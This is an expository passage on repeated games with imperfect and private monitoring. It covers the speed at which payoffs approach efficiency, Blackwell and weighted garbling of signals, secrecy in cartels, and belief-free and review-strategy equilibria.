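The proof uses a running total of the evidence, L. Each signal adds its *likelihood ratio difference*, (p − p′)/p, whose variance is detectability. A good result adds (1/2 − 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and a bad one subtracts 1/2. While player 1 cooperates, the two results are equally likely, so L is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected future value always equals its current value.

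Now let x_s be the difference between player 1's payoff in period s and the target of 2. To deter a defection in period t, later payoffs must depend strongly enough on that period's signal:

gain in period t ≤ expected value of ℓ_t × (δx_{t+1} + δ²x_{t+2} + …),

where ℓ_t is the evidence from period t. Adding these conditions over all periods, with their discount weights, gives

average gain ≤ (1 − δ) × Σ δ^(s−1) × expected value of (L_{s−1} × x_s).

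A change in player 1's payoff in period s thus helps deter defections in all earlier periods, and its total effect is proportional to the evidence accumulated so far. Near the target, player 1 must cooperate almost all the time, so the average gain on the left-hand side is close to 1.

Every departure from the target also reduces efficiency. At a corner, the loss is at least proportional to the size of the departure. Players therefore lose the least by keeping to the efficient actions until the evidence is extreme, then changing payoffs as much as possible. This amounts to using a strict test over many periods, as in a review strategy.

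Players cannot make the loss arbitrarily small by relying on ever more extreme evidence, because such evidence is too rare. After 10,000 periods of cooperation, L has a standard deviation of 50. If payoffs can change by up to 2, but only when L is at least three standard deviations from zero, these changes can supply about 0.9 of the 1 unit of incentive required. With a cutoff of six standard deviations, they supply only about a millionth of a unit.

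For the general case, Sugaya and Wolitzky use a *large-deviation bound*, which limits the probability of extreme totals. After T periods, the probability that L is at least x in absolute value is at most

2 × exp(−x²/(2KT)),

where K measures how much the evidence from one period can vary. In this game K is 1/4. Over the roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods that matter, L typically reaches a size of order 1/√(1 − δ). Totals larger than this by a factor of much more than √(−log(1 − δ)) are too improbable to provide the necessary incentives, which gives the bound on the loss.

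On a smooth frontier with β = 2, small departures lose little efficiency, since the loss is proportional to x². It is therefore best to change payoffs a little after every signal, in proportion to L. Public transfers already do roughly this, so the players have little reason to wait and keep the signals secret.

An earlier version of the paper, *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024), adds that a smooth frontier does not help review strategies. Reviews rely on rare but large changes in payoffs, which lose about as much efficiency on a curved frontier as at a corner. The loss from reviews therefore still shrinks only at about the square-root rate, while with transfers it shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ.

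### A review that attains the logarithmic factor

Suppose the mediator reviews player 1's results over T periods, with T proportional to 1/(1 − δ). Player 1 fails the review if the number of good results is more than z standard deviations below its expected value. For large T, this number is approximately normally distributed. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard normal curve at z, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2).

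A single defection matters only if it changes the review from pass to fail, which happens with probability of order φ(z)/√T. A player who always cooperates fails with probability of about φ(z)/z when z is large. For a given amount of deterrence, the loss from mistaken punishment is therefore proportional to √T/z, so raising z reduces it.

But the cutoff cannot be too strict. Player 1's gain from defecting once has weight 1 − δ, while failing the review can lower player 1's payoff by only a bounded amount. The probability that one defection changes the result of the review must therefore be at least of order 1 − δ, which requires φ(z) to be at least of order √(1 − δ). Since φ(z) is proportional to e^(−z²/2), z can be at most of order √(−log(1 − δ)). At that cutoff, the loss is of order √(1 − δ)/√(−log(1 − δ)), the limit in Theorem 1.

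This is an exact equilibrium of the blind game, by Proposition 1 of the 2025 paper. After each failed review, the mediator with some probability switches permanently to defection and R. Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 2004 that, for reviews of this kind, it is enough to check that player 1 does not gain by defecting once at the start of a review or by defecting throughout.

For example, suppose δ = 0.9999 and each review lasts 5,000 periods. If player 1 always cooperates, the expected number of good results is 2,500. If 2,416 or fewer count as failure, player 1 still fails about 0.9 percent of the time. One defection raises the probability of failure by about 0.00017. To deter it, the mediator has to end cooperation after about 96 percent of failures. Each player's average payoff is then about 0.013 below the efficient payoff of 2.

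The table gives the strictest workable cutoff when each review lasts half of 1/(1 − δ) periods.

| δ | Periods per review | Cutoff in standard deviations below the expected number | Probability that a cooperating player fails | Loss per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 2.4 | 0.9% | 0.0133 |
| 0.999999 | 500,000 | 3.2 | 0.07% | 0.00103 |
| 0.99999999 | 50,000,000 | 3.9 | 0.006% | 0.000088 |

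From each row to the next, 1 − δ falls by a factor of 100. The loss falls by a factor of about 13 and then about 12, more than the factor of 10 that a square-root rate would give, because more patient players can use a stricter cutoff.

Constant factors can easily outweigh this advantage. At δ = 0.9999, the players' combined loss is about 0.027 under the review. For public transfers, the earlier circle calculation, applied to the corner of this game, gives about 0.014. That calculation covers only the circle's highest point, so a complete public equilibrium would lose somewhat more. Even so, the logarithmic factor of 3 does not imply that a review beats transfers by that factor, or that it beats them at all at this δ.

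### Feedback for an employee

Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain a sharper result for a principal who hires an agent. In each period, the agent chooses effort a, with disutility ψ(a), and receives consumption c, with utility u(c). The principal wants effort but sees only a noisy signal of it. The principal can commit to a long-term contract and decide whether the agent also sees the signals.

Let F(w) be the principal's highest profit if effort were observable and the agent's average payoff were w. Theorem 3 states that, with or without feedback, the principal's best profit falls short of F(w) by

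((1 − δ)/δ) × (ψ′(a)²/I(a)) × (−F″(w)/2),

plus terms that become negligible relative to 1 − δ. Here a is the efficient effort when the agent's payoff is w.

- ψ′(a) is the *marginal cost of effort*, or how much the agent saves by working slightly less. A larger saving requires larger rewards and penalties.
- I(a) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitively the signal probabilities respond to a small change in effort. It plays the same role as detectability, but for small deviations. If effort shifts the average of a normally distributed signal one for one, I(a) is 1 divided by the variance of the noise.
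- F″(w) is the *curvature of the principal's profit*. It is negative because the agent values each additional unit of consumption less. Making the agent's payoff vary therefore costs the principal money, even if the average stays the same.

To motivate effort with the least loss, the principal changes the agent's continuation payoff in proportion to the evidence in each signal. The variance of each change is ((1 − δ)/δ)² × ψ′(a)²/I(a). Over the roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods that matter, these variances add up to order 1 − δ. The loss is this sum times half the curvature.

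Suppose that effort costs a²/4, consumption is worth 2√c, and the agent's average payoff is 1. With observable effort, the principal would ask for an effort of 2, give the agent consumption of 1 and keep a profit of 1. The marginal cost of effort is then 1, and F″ is −1/4. If the signal equals effort plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, the Fisher information is 1/4. The formula gives a loss of 0.5 × (1 − δ)/δ, or about 0.01 at δ = 0.98. Doubling the standard deviation would quadruple the loss, but telling the agent the results would not change the loss to first order.

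Hiding signals gains the principal so little because, under a good contract, a patient agent's continuation payoff changes very slowly and stays close to w for a long time. Even an agent who sees every signal therefore learns little that the principal could usefully have hidden.

The theorem requires u″(c)/u′(c)³ to stay below some negative number at every level of consumption, where u is the agent's utility function. With its sign reversed, this ratio measures how quickly the extra consumption needed per unit of utility rises as the agent's utility rises. The condition prevents very large rewards from providing incentives at little cost. For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, Sugaya and Wolitzky state that it holds if the coefficient of risk aversion is at least 1/2, the value in the example. If the condition fails, a review with rare but very large bonuses might reduce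 even the first-order loss.

### The assumptions behind these limits

Theorem 1 needs full support because players with perfect monitoring can attain many efficient payoffs exactly. If everyone can see what some players do, as when a principal publicly offers a contract, the condition applies only to the other players, whose deviations must not change which signals are possible.

The theorem also requires thin tails, meaning that very strong evidence must be rare enough for the likelihood ratio difference to satisfy the kind of exponential bound used in the proof. This condition holds whenever there are finitely many signals. With fatter tails, the loss might shrink faster.

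Under normal noise, evidence of the very small changes in effort behind Theorem 3 is itself normally distributed, so its tails are thin enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky also list normal noise as an example for Theorem 1, but for a deviation of fixed size the likelihood ratio is log-normal, and its upper tail is too fat for the condition as they state it. They had suggested in their 2022 paper that normal noise might allow faster convergence at a corner.

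The matching public equilibria need pairwise identification, which means that signals distinguish one player's deviation from another's. The limit on what hidden signals can achieve holds without it.

The comparison also holds when players become more patient while their signals become less informative. The loss then depends on (1 − δ)/K, where K is the measure of evidence in the large-deviation bound, if the transfers needed under public monitoring grow no faster than 1/√K. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether Theorem 3 extends in the same way.

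### Why other models find large gains

Hiding signals helps most in models where players with public information cannot transfer future payoffs, such as those of Holmström and Milgrom, Fuchs, and Pearce and colleagues. Theorem 1's limit on how fast payoffs approach efficiency also applies to the partnership with one joint result, even when signals are hidden. The partners gain so much from secrecy only because they do so poorly when signals are public.

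Rahman's mediator for a cartel hides information and also secretly randomizes its recommendations. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain in the 2024 version of their paper that this randomization lets the mediator work out who deviated, which makes transfers possible again.

In all these models, pooling signals over many periods has the same statistical benefit of making the evidence more reliable. But it also requires larger rewards and punishments, which are harder to deliver by moving payoff from one player to another. In a relationship where such transfers work well, the two effects nearly cancel. In a single project, or when nobody can identify the deviator, players cannot use these transfers anyway, so only the statistical benefit remains.

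Other findings of large gains concern players who are not very patient. Kandori and Obara's private strategies can raise payoffs at a fixed δ even in games where the public folk theorem holds. This is consistent with a limit on the rate of convergence. Sugaya and Wolitzky caution in their 2024 version that the rate omits details of the game that can matter more when δ is far from 1. So whether the rate is a good guide to the value of feedback depends on the application.

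An agent can also learn about the task itself from feedback. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, study an agent whose performance measure is all-or-nothing. In their solution, the agent first works without feedback. The solution ends with full transparency, when the agent stops as soon as performance reaches a threshold. Sugaya and Wolitzky place this model outside their comparison because it has a changing state. In a repeated game, past results affect later play and payoffs only through the players' strategies.

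Players can do better under private monitoring, where they see hidden, noisy signals, than under perfect monitoring, where they see every action exactly. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2013), in *Perfect Versus Imperfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, found that this can be true even when a mediator assists the players under perfect monitoring. When players are patient, the advantage disappears if the mediator can use the whole history of actions and recommendations, but it can remain if the mediator can use only past actions.

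## Whether more informative signals always help

*The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) proves a version of the common view that better monitoring helps cooperation, and the result holds at any discount factor. The gains from late reporting and private monitoring seem to conflict with this view. The exceptions arise when signals are private or carry information about something other than past actions.

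### Adding noise to a signal

One signal is a *garbling* of another if one can produce it by adding noise to the other, where the noise does not depend on what the players did. The original signal is then more informative in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell, who introduced this comparison in the early 1950s. If p′(y′ | a) is the probability of the original signal y′ after actions a, and φ(y | y′) is the probability that the noise turns y′ into y, the garbled signal has probability

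p(y | a) = Σ φ(y | y′)p′(y′ | a),

where the sum runs over all original signals.

Take the partnership in which a joint result is bad with probability 0.2 if both partners cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. Suppose a clerk reports the opposite of the true result 10 percent of the time. The partners then see a bad report with probability 0.26 if both cooperate and still 0.5 if one defects. By the earlier formula for joint punishment, the clerk's mistakes raise each partner's loss from 0.67 to 1.08 and lower the best average payoff from 1.33 to 0.92.

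Many pairs of signals are not ranked. In the first section's partnership, a bad result had probability 0.1 after joint cooperation and 0.4 after a defection. It was 4 times as likely after a defection, compared with 2.5 times here, so it was stronger evidence of a defection. But a good result was only 1.5 times as likely after joint cooperation, compared with 1.6 times here, so it was weaker evidence of cooperation. Adding noise to either signal therefore cannot produce the other.

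### Simulating the worse signal

Kandori proved that, for equilibria without randomized actions, the set of equilibrium payoffs at a given δ never shrinks when the public signal becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense. Kim and Obara give the argument for perfect public equilibria in general, using the self-generation method of Abreu and colleagues.

The idea is that players with the better signal can add the noise themselves. If they would have received the continuation payoffs w(y) after the worse signal, they can use

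w′(y′) = Σ φ(y | y′)w(y)

after the better one. Each w′(y′) is an average of equilibrium payoffs, which the players can produce with a public coin toss. Every action leads to the same expected continuation payoff as before, so the incentives are also the same.

At δ = 0.98, for example, partners who rely on the clerk each expect a payoff of 0.917 after a good report and 0.832 after a bad one. If they see the true result instead, they can copy this scheme with expected payoffs of 0.908 each after a good result and 0.840 after a bad one.

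The partners can also improve on it. Both new numbers are below 0.917, the highest payoff in the old set, so they can raise both by 0.0085 without changing the difference that deters defection. This raises their starting payoff, which allows another increase, and so on up to 1.33.

Kandori also identified the directions in which the payoff set expands. A similar argument shows that the set must grow strictly if the noise can turn any signal into any other and the old set has an extreme point that is not a one-shot equilibrium payoff. Continuation payoffs at that point must vary with the signal, or nobody would have an incentive to comply. Averaging them leaves room to shift them all slightly in either of two opposite directions, and the starting payoff shifts with them. An extreme point cannot lie midway between two other points of the old set, so at least one of these shifts moves the starting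 payoff outside that set.

The comparison isolates the effect of information only if expected payoffs stay the same when the signal changes. But a player's realized payoff usually depends on the signal, so changing the signal's probabilities can change expected payoffs too. In the partnership, a cooperating partner could receive 4 after a good result and −6 after a bad one, which averages to 2 if the other cooperates and −1 if the other defects. Under the clerk's probabilities, the same realized payoffs would make joint cooperation worth only 1.4. Kandori therefore adjusts the realized payoffs, here to 5.25 and −7.25, so that the averages remain 2 and −1.

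The blog post *Information in Repeated Games* (2010) applies the theorem to Edward Green and Robert Porter's model of an oligopoly, in which firms see a market price that depends on both their output and random demand. As demand becomes less noisy, the best symmetric equilibrium improves and the worst one becomes a harsher punishment. In a real market, steadier demand could also change expected profits, which the theorem holds fixed.

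Players can simulate noise because they see the signal after acting and, under public strategies, don't need the true signal once they have tossed a coin to add the noise. They cannot simulate a delay this way, because partners who agree to ignore their results until the end of a block still see them and could act on them early. Private strategies cause a similar problem, since a player could use the true signal to guess what another player privately intends to do next.

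### A rare accurate signal against a frequent weaker one

Blackwell's comparison leaves unranked many signals that very patient players would rank easily. Kim and Obara extend it with *weighted garbling*, which adds a weight γ(y′) ≥ 0 for each original signal:

p(y | a) = Σ γ(y′)φ(y | y′)p′(y′ | a).

The weights cannot depend on the actions, and they average to 1 whatever the players do. In effect, the original signal needs to be more informative only when a certain event occurs, and the players' actions must not affect its probability.

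Their main example is the earlier comparison between a weaker signal that players see every period and a better one they see only occasionally. Each signal indicates, sometimes wrongly, whether both players cooperated. The table applies this comparison to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with illustrative probabilities.

| | Weaker signal in every period | Better signal in 1 percent of periods |
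|---|---|---|
| Probability that the signal is wrong | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Lowest δ at which the players can cooperate | 0.5 | 0.983 |
| Best average payoff above that δ | 1.67 | 1.94 |

Neither kind of monitoring is a garbling of the other, but the weaker kind is a weighted garbling of the better one, with a weight of 100 on each of the two informative signals and 0 on seeing nothing.

If the players saw the better signal in every period, they would need only a small punishment after each sign of a defection. When they see it in 1 percent of periods, they punish a hundredth as often and each punishment has to be 100 times as large, so the average loss is the same. But a punishment that large may not fit within the feasible payoffs. At δ = 0.98, each player's continuation payoff would have to fall by about 2.27, but cooperation is worth only 2, so the players cannot cooperate at all. With the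 weaker signal they would get 1.67. At δ = 0.99, the required fall is 1.12, and they get 1.94 with the better signal.

Kim and Obara prove that if the limit set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs as δ approaches 1 has full dimension under one monitoring structure, it is at least as large under any structure they rank higher. Perfect monitoring shares the top of their ranking with all structures in which every combination of actions sometimes produces a signal that no other combination can, such as all-or-nothing monitoring.

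The ranking matters most where the folk theorem fails. If players can already approach every feasible payoff above the minmax, a better signal cannot enlarge the limit set. Kim and Obara show that a strictly better signal raises the maximal score in a given direction if the players previously had to destroy payoff to provide incentives, as the players in the table do. At a fixed δ, a better signal can help even where the folk theorem holds, because the players need smaller transfers.

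### News about the next period

In a stochastic game, where the stage game depends on a changing state such as the level of demand, a more informative signal can reduce the payoffs players can achieve at a fixed δ, even under public strategies. In Kim's 2019 example, the better information about past actions comes partly from the next state, which also determines the payoffs available from then on. Players who try to simulate the worse signal may therefore need to punish in a state where no sufficiently severe punishment exists.

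Kim and Obara show that this problem disappears in the limit if the set of equilibrium payoffs becomes the same from every starting state. This happens, for instance, if the game can move from any state to any other, whatever the players do. Very patient players then care little about which state comes next.

Kloosterman (2015), in *Public information in Markov games*, studies public signals about future states when players see each other's actions perfectly. He considers equilibria in which everyone always acts alike and finds that, under a condition on the curvature of payoffs, more informative signals can only shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs at any fixed δ.

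More informative signals can do harm when the news is bad. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 to each of two partners in a busy period and 1 in a slow one, and each period is equally likely to be busy or slow. A partner always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. If both defect, each gets 0, and a partner who cooperates alone gets −1. If the partners know only whether the current period is busy or slow, they expect future cooperation to be worth an average of 2 per period, so they can always cooperate when δ is at least 1/3.

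Now suppose the partners learn one period in advance whether the next will be busy or slow. At δ = 0.4, future cooperation is worth 0.4 × (1 + 0.4 × 2/0.6) ≈ 0.93 today to a partner who expects a slow period, which is less than the 1 gained by defecting. The partners therefore cannot cooperate before slow periods. This lowers the value of future cooperation before busy periods to 0.4 × (1.5 + 0.4 × 1/0.6) ≈ 0.87, so they cannot cooperate then either, and their average payoff drops from 2 to 0.

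A good forecast strengthens the partners' incentive to cooperate, but they gain nothing from an incentive stronger than cooperation requires. They also cannot ignore the forecast, because each sees it before deciding what to do.

### Cartels that keep their sales private

Several cartels hid their members' figures from one another. In the isostatic graphite cartel, members passed round a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so everyone saw only the total. Members of a plasterboard cartel reported to an industry group that returned only aggregate figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why this secrecy could help them collude.

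They note that more information can make cheating easier to detect, help the cartel adapt its prices to market conditions, and help a firm choose the most profitable way to cheat. Their main theorem concerns firms that divide up the market. Each firm charges the monopoly price in its home market, where it produces most cheaply, and stays out of the others.

The theorem's assumptions remove the first two effects. A firm always notices when a rival enters its home market, and it can set its best price there without knowing conditions elsewhere. Firms also know each other's costs, so they can punish an intruder as harshly as possible. More precise information about rivals' past prices and sales can then only help a firm cheat, and it weakly raises the discount factor that the cartel needs to earn its maximum profits.

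For example, suppose there are ten firms, each with its own home market, and the quantity sold in each market is s minus the price. The markets are paired, and in every period s is 3 in one market of each pair and 4 in the other. Each market keeps its value of s from one period to the next with probability 0.9. Firms supply their home market at no cost and other markets at a cost of 1 per unit. Each firm knows last period's demand in its home market, and charges 1.55 there if s was 3 and 1.95 if it was 4.

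Total industry sales are the same in every period, so an intruder cannot use them to tell which of the eight markets outside its own pair are strong. Its best plan is to charge just under 1.55 in all of them, which earns about 1.07 per market. If it sees every firm's past prices and sales, it can charge just under 1.95 in the strong markets and earn an average of 1.35. The firms need a discount factor of about 0.79 to deter the first plan and about 0.82 to deter the second.

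This does not contradict Kandori's theorem, which assumes public signals. When signals are private, Sugaya and Wolitzky point out, players cannot force one another to add noise to their information before using it. The mechanism also differs from Kloosterman's, in which partners defect because they learn that future cooperation is worth less. The firms here defect because they learn where cheating is most profitable.

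In more recent work, an intermediary, such as a shared pricing algorithm, chooses what colluding firms learn about demand or costs. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, find that the most profitable policy is *upper censorship*, which generally means revealing the state when it is below a cutoff and otherwise disclosing only that it is above the cutoff. The resulting prices are rigid and in some states exceed the monopoly price.

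### When perfect monitoring sets an upper bound

Private monitoring can outperform perfect monitoring even when nothing about the physical environment changes. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, give an example with δ = 1/6:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays M | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
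| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays T** | 0, 3 | 6, −3 | −6, −3 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, −3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

Only the action pair (U, L) gives the players a total payoff above 3, but player 1 is tempted to switch to D. Players this impatient can prevent the switch only with an immediate reward, so (T, M) must follow (U, L) with probability above 3/5. If player 2 knows that (U, L) has just occurred, player 2 expects T with at least that probability and so switches from M to L.

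Under private monitoring, player 2 can remain unsure whether player 1 chose U or D. Suppose player 1 chooses U a third of the time and D otherwise, then plays T after U and B after D. Player 2 always gets a signal to play M if player 1 chose U, and gets the same signal half the time if player 1 chose D. On seeing it, player 2 considers T and B equally likely and is willing to play M. This arrangement rewards player 1 for playing U, and the players' average payoffs can add up to more than 3. Under perfect monitoring the sum cannot exceed 3, even if a mediator privately recommends actions to the players.

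For two players, this advantage disappears once δ exceeds a cutoff. Sugaya and Wolitzky require that some feasible payoffs vᵢ be high enough to deter every possible deviation by either player i, if a deviator gets only the minmax payoff mᵢ from then on:

δ(vᵢ − mᵢ) > (1 − δ)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the player's largest possible gain from a deviation. The cutoff is 1/3 in the first section's prisoner's dilemma and 19/25 in the example above. Beyond it, no private monitoring structure can achieve a higher total payoff than perfect monitoring with a mediator, whatever positive weights one gives the players.

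The proof starts with a mediator who sees all actions, while each player sees only their own actions and recommendations. When δ is above the cutoff, revealing the past to both players can tempt at most one of them to deviate from efficient play. The mediator can avoid tempting that player by basing new recommendations only on what that player already knew. Further changes, which do not lower the weighted total, ensure that the player who could be tempted is the same throughout.

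The resulting bound can be tighter than the limit set by feasible payoffs. In one example, two firms choose among four price levels, and δ is 1/2. A firm could get at most 87.5 if its rival only had to receive at least its minmax payoff of 25. But the rival can gain 25 today by undercutting, so it needs a continuation payoff of at least 50, which leaves the first firm at most 75 in later periods. The first firm can get 90 today, so its average is at most 82.5. Impatience alone therefore lowers the bound by 5, however well or badly the firms observe each other.

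*Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) gives a payoff bound for any number of players. The bound is attainable in some classes of games, including those in which the stage game satisfies a concavity condition, but not in all games.

### Three changes that often come together

Whether better information helps depends on which of three changes it involves.

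| Change | How it helps | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper signals about past actions | Players punish by mistake less often | Not at all under public strategies in an ordinary repeated game |
| Wider access to the same signals | More players can respond to a deviation | Players learn when deviating is safe or profitable |
| More information about states or payoffs | Players can adapt their actions to conditions | Players learn when cooperation is worth little or cheating pays best |

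When a trade association publishes every member's sales, cheating becomes easier to detect, every firm sees the evidence, and firms learn where demand is strong. The lysine cartel needed individual figures because its members could not otherwise tell who had overproduced. Members of a cartel that divides the market by region may already know who has entered whose territory, so publishing the same figures may do the cartel more harm than good.

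When firms cannot always detect entry, an intermediate amount of information can be best for the cartel. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of this case, the best amount falls as demand becomes more persistent, because a firm considering entry can then judge current conditions better from past sales. In another example, firms need information about other markets to set the right price in their own, and the best amount rises with the discount factor. More patient firms are less tempted to cheat, so they can use more information to set prices without endangering the agreement.

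## Whether efficiency survives when each player sees only private signals

When signals are private, players have no shared record they can use to decide when to cooperate or punish. They have to guess what the others have seen, and a player who is supposed to punish may doubt that punishment is due.

### Why a trigger strategy fails

Suppose that in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, each player privately sees a good or bad signal about the other's action. The signals are wrong 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. Each player plans to cooperate until they see a bad signal, then defect forever.

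In the first period both cooperate, but player 1 sees a bad signal. Player 1 knows that player 2 planned to cooperate, so the signal must be an error. Player 2 most likely saw a good signal and will cooperate again. At δ = 0.98, player 1 expects an average payoff of about 0.06 from punishing as planned and about 1.01 from carrying on as if the signal had been good. Player 1 therefore won't punish, and player 2 can safely defect in the first period.

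More accurate signals do not solve the problem. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) considers a two-period version in which the players' signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given the actions, one player's signal carries no information about the other's. If both players strictly prefer to follow the plan, both must defect in the first period, however rare errors are. Trigger strategies work only when errors are impossible, because a bad signal then proves a defection.

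Strategies that punish bad signals can also work if the two players' signals are accurate and almost always agree, since a bad signal then suggests that the other player has seen one too. George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed that some public equilibria survive when a public signal becomes slightly private. Roughly, the players must have strict incentives and base their actions on a limited number of recent periods.

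The recursive method of Abreu and colleagues also does not work with private signals, because it requires a shared record. A player's best action depends on what the other has probably seen. By the tenth period, the other player may have seen any of 512 sequences of good and bad signals, and the two players generally assign different probabilities to them. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* attributes the complexity of these games to this lack of common information. Sugaya's 2011 working paper *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* quotes Kandori, who in 2002 called the question of whether the folk theorem extends to these games "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory".

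Randomization can make a trigger strategy credible. Suppose δ is 0.36 and each player follows the trigger strategy with about 92 percent probability and otherwise defects from the start. After a bad signal in the first period, a player is about 90 percent sure that the other defected, so punishing is the best reply. After a good signal, the player is about 99 percent sure that the other will cooperate again. Each player's average payoff is about 1.77. More patient players can run many such games in rotation. At δ = 0.98, if they treat every fiftieth period as part of the same game, the discount factor within each game is about 0.36.

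In 1997, Tadashi Sekiguchi used trigger strategies of this kind to approach full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as monitoring becomes almost perfect. Players in such equilibria must track their beliefs about each other's past, and Wolitzky calls the constructions delicate and difficult to generalize.

### Restoring a public record by talking

Players who can communicate can create a public record by announcing their private signals. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems for games with such announcements. Future play depends only on what players report, so methods developed for public signals apply. But players must be willing to report honestly, and a firm that gains when a rival is punished has a reason to report poor sales regardless of its actual sales.

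Kandori and Matsushima's solution is to make each player's future payoff independent of that player's own report (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024, *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*). With three firms, for example, firm 3's report can determine transfers between firms 1 and 2, so firm 3 neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. This requires that, for any two players, the other players' signals reveal a deviation by either and show which one deviated. For instance, firm 3's sales might fall mainly in the north when firm 1 cuts its price and mainly in the south when firm 2 does.

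With only two players, no third player can report on them. Suppose each partner privately sees a bad signal about the other with probability 0.2 after cooperation and 0.5 after a defection. To deter defection, a bad report must lower the reported partner's payoff by 1/0.3, in units of the one-period weight. This amount cannot go to the reporting partner, who would then have a reason to lie. Each partner therefore loses 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67 per period on average, as much as under joint punishment.

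Compte showed that players can reduce such losses by delaying their reports. If the partners report only once every T periods, and punish a partner only when all T signals about that partner were bad, the loss falls to 0.67/T. This is the same gain as in the model of Pearce and colleagues, where partners learn their joint results in blocks. The delay works because the signals are conditionally independent, so partners cannot infer from their own signals whether they are already safe from punishment.

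*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) assumes only individual full rank when players can exchange messages that don't directly affect their payoffs. Its result covers payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium.

These theorems are little help where players cannot talk, as when antitrust law forbids competing firms to exchange such reports. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski also object that communication brings back public information, although one reason to study private monitoring was to find out whether cooperation survives without such information.

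### Making the other player's history irrelevant

Players don't need to guess what the others have seen if their strategies are optimal in every case. Such strategies form a *belief-free equilibrium*. Wolitzky constructs one for the prisoner's dilemma, using two states much like those that Kandori and Obara use when players combine a public signal with private memory.

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, with signals that are wrong 1 percent of the time and δ = 0.98, the strategy works as follows:

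- In the friendly state, a player cooperates. After a bad signal, the player becomes hostile with a probability of about 1.05 percent.
- In the hostile state, a player defects. After a good signal, the player becomes friendly with a probability of about 1.05 percent.

Against a friendly opponent, defecting gains 1 today, or 0.02 after weighting. It also raises the probability that the opponent becomes hostile by about 1.03 percentage points. A hostile opponent lowers a player's average payoff by about 1.98, so the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.0103 × 1.98, which is also 0.02. Against a hostile opponent, cooperating loses 0.02 today but raises the probability that the opponent becomes friendly again by just enough to offset the loss. Both actions are therefore equally good against either type of opponent, and a player loses nothing by becoming hostile after a signal that was probably an error.

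Each player expects about 1.99 if the other starts in the friendly state. When signals are wrong with probability ε, the payoff is 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε), provided the players are patient enough. If signals are wrong 20 percent of the time, the payoff is about 1.67, and greater patience does not raise it. This strategy therefore approaches efficiency as errors disappear, but not as players grow more patient while the error rate stays fixed.

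In 2002, Michele Piccione and, separately, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki used belief-free equilibria to prove the folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with almost perfect monitoring. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski characterized the payoffs of belief-free equilibria for general games in 2005. Sugaya notes that, except in the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria do not attain all feasible payoffs above the minmax.

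Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, explains the upper limit on such payoffs. If several actions are always optimal, always choosing the worst of them is optimal too, so the equilibrium payoff cannot exceed the payoff from doing that. Suppose a firm can punish its rival only by closing for a period, during which the firm itself earns nothing. If the firm must be indifferent between closing and cooperating in every period, closing forever is also a best reply, so its equilibrium payoff is 0, however profitable cooperation would have been.

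In 2011, Kandori introduced *weakly belief-free equilibria*, in which a player's best action may depend on what the others probably saw in the latest period, but not on what they saw earlier. Players therefore need beliefs about only one period of signals, and these beliefs do not grow more complicated over time. Belief-free equilibria are a special case, and Kandori showed that the larger class can achieve higher payoffs.

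### Judging long reviews instead of single periods

Players can avoid the loss from reacting to each signal separately by collecting signals over many periods. Matsushima's *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring* (2001) proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals and almost no requirement on their accuracy. The players do not communicate, toss public coins or randomize. Matsushima published a two-player version in 2004.

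The method divides the game into long review phases. At the start of each phase, each player is indifferent between cooperating throughout and defecting throughout, whatever the other has seen. During the phase, each player counts the good signals they see, and the count determines how likely they are to be generous to the other in the next phase.

For example, suppose signals are wrong 20 percent of the time and a phase lasts 1,000 periods. A player who always cooperates produces about 800 good signals. The other player sets a target of 850 and imposes a penalty of 1/0.6, measured in one-period payoffs, for each good signal below the target. Defecting in one period lowers the probability of a good signal from 0.8 to 0.2, so it raises the expected penalty by 1, which offsets the gain of 1 from defecting. Ignoring discounting within the phase, a player who always cooperates loses about 50/0.6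 in total, or 0.083 per period. If players react to each signal separately, the loss is 0.33 per period.

A cooperating player has a probability of about 0.00003 of reaching 850 good signals. Longer phases let players move the target closer to the expected share of 80 percent, so the loss approaches zero as patience grows. Because signals are conditionally independent, players learn nothing about their own count from the signals they see, so they have no reason to relax towards the end of a phase.

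Yamamoto extended the method to games with any number of players and proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Since several players may have to agree on whom to punish, they use some phases to send messages through their actions and others to check that they understood one another. Yamamoto also showed that payoffs achievable with independent signals remain achievable when the signals are slightly correlated. But in many games other than the prisoner's dilemma, the method reaches only some of the feasible payoffs above the minmax.

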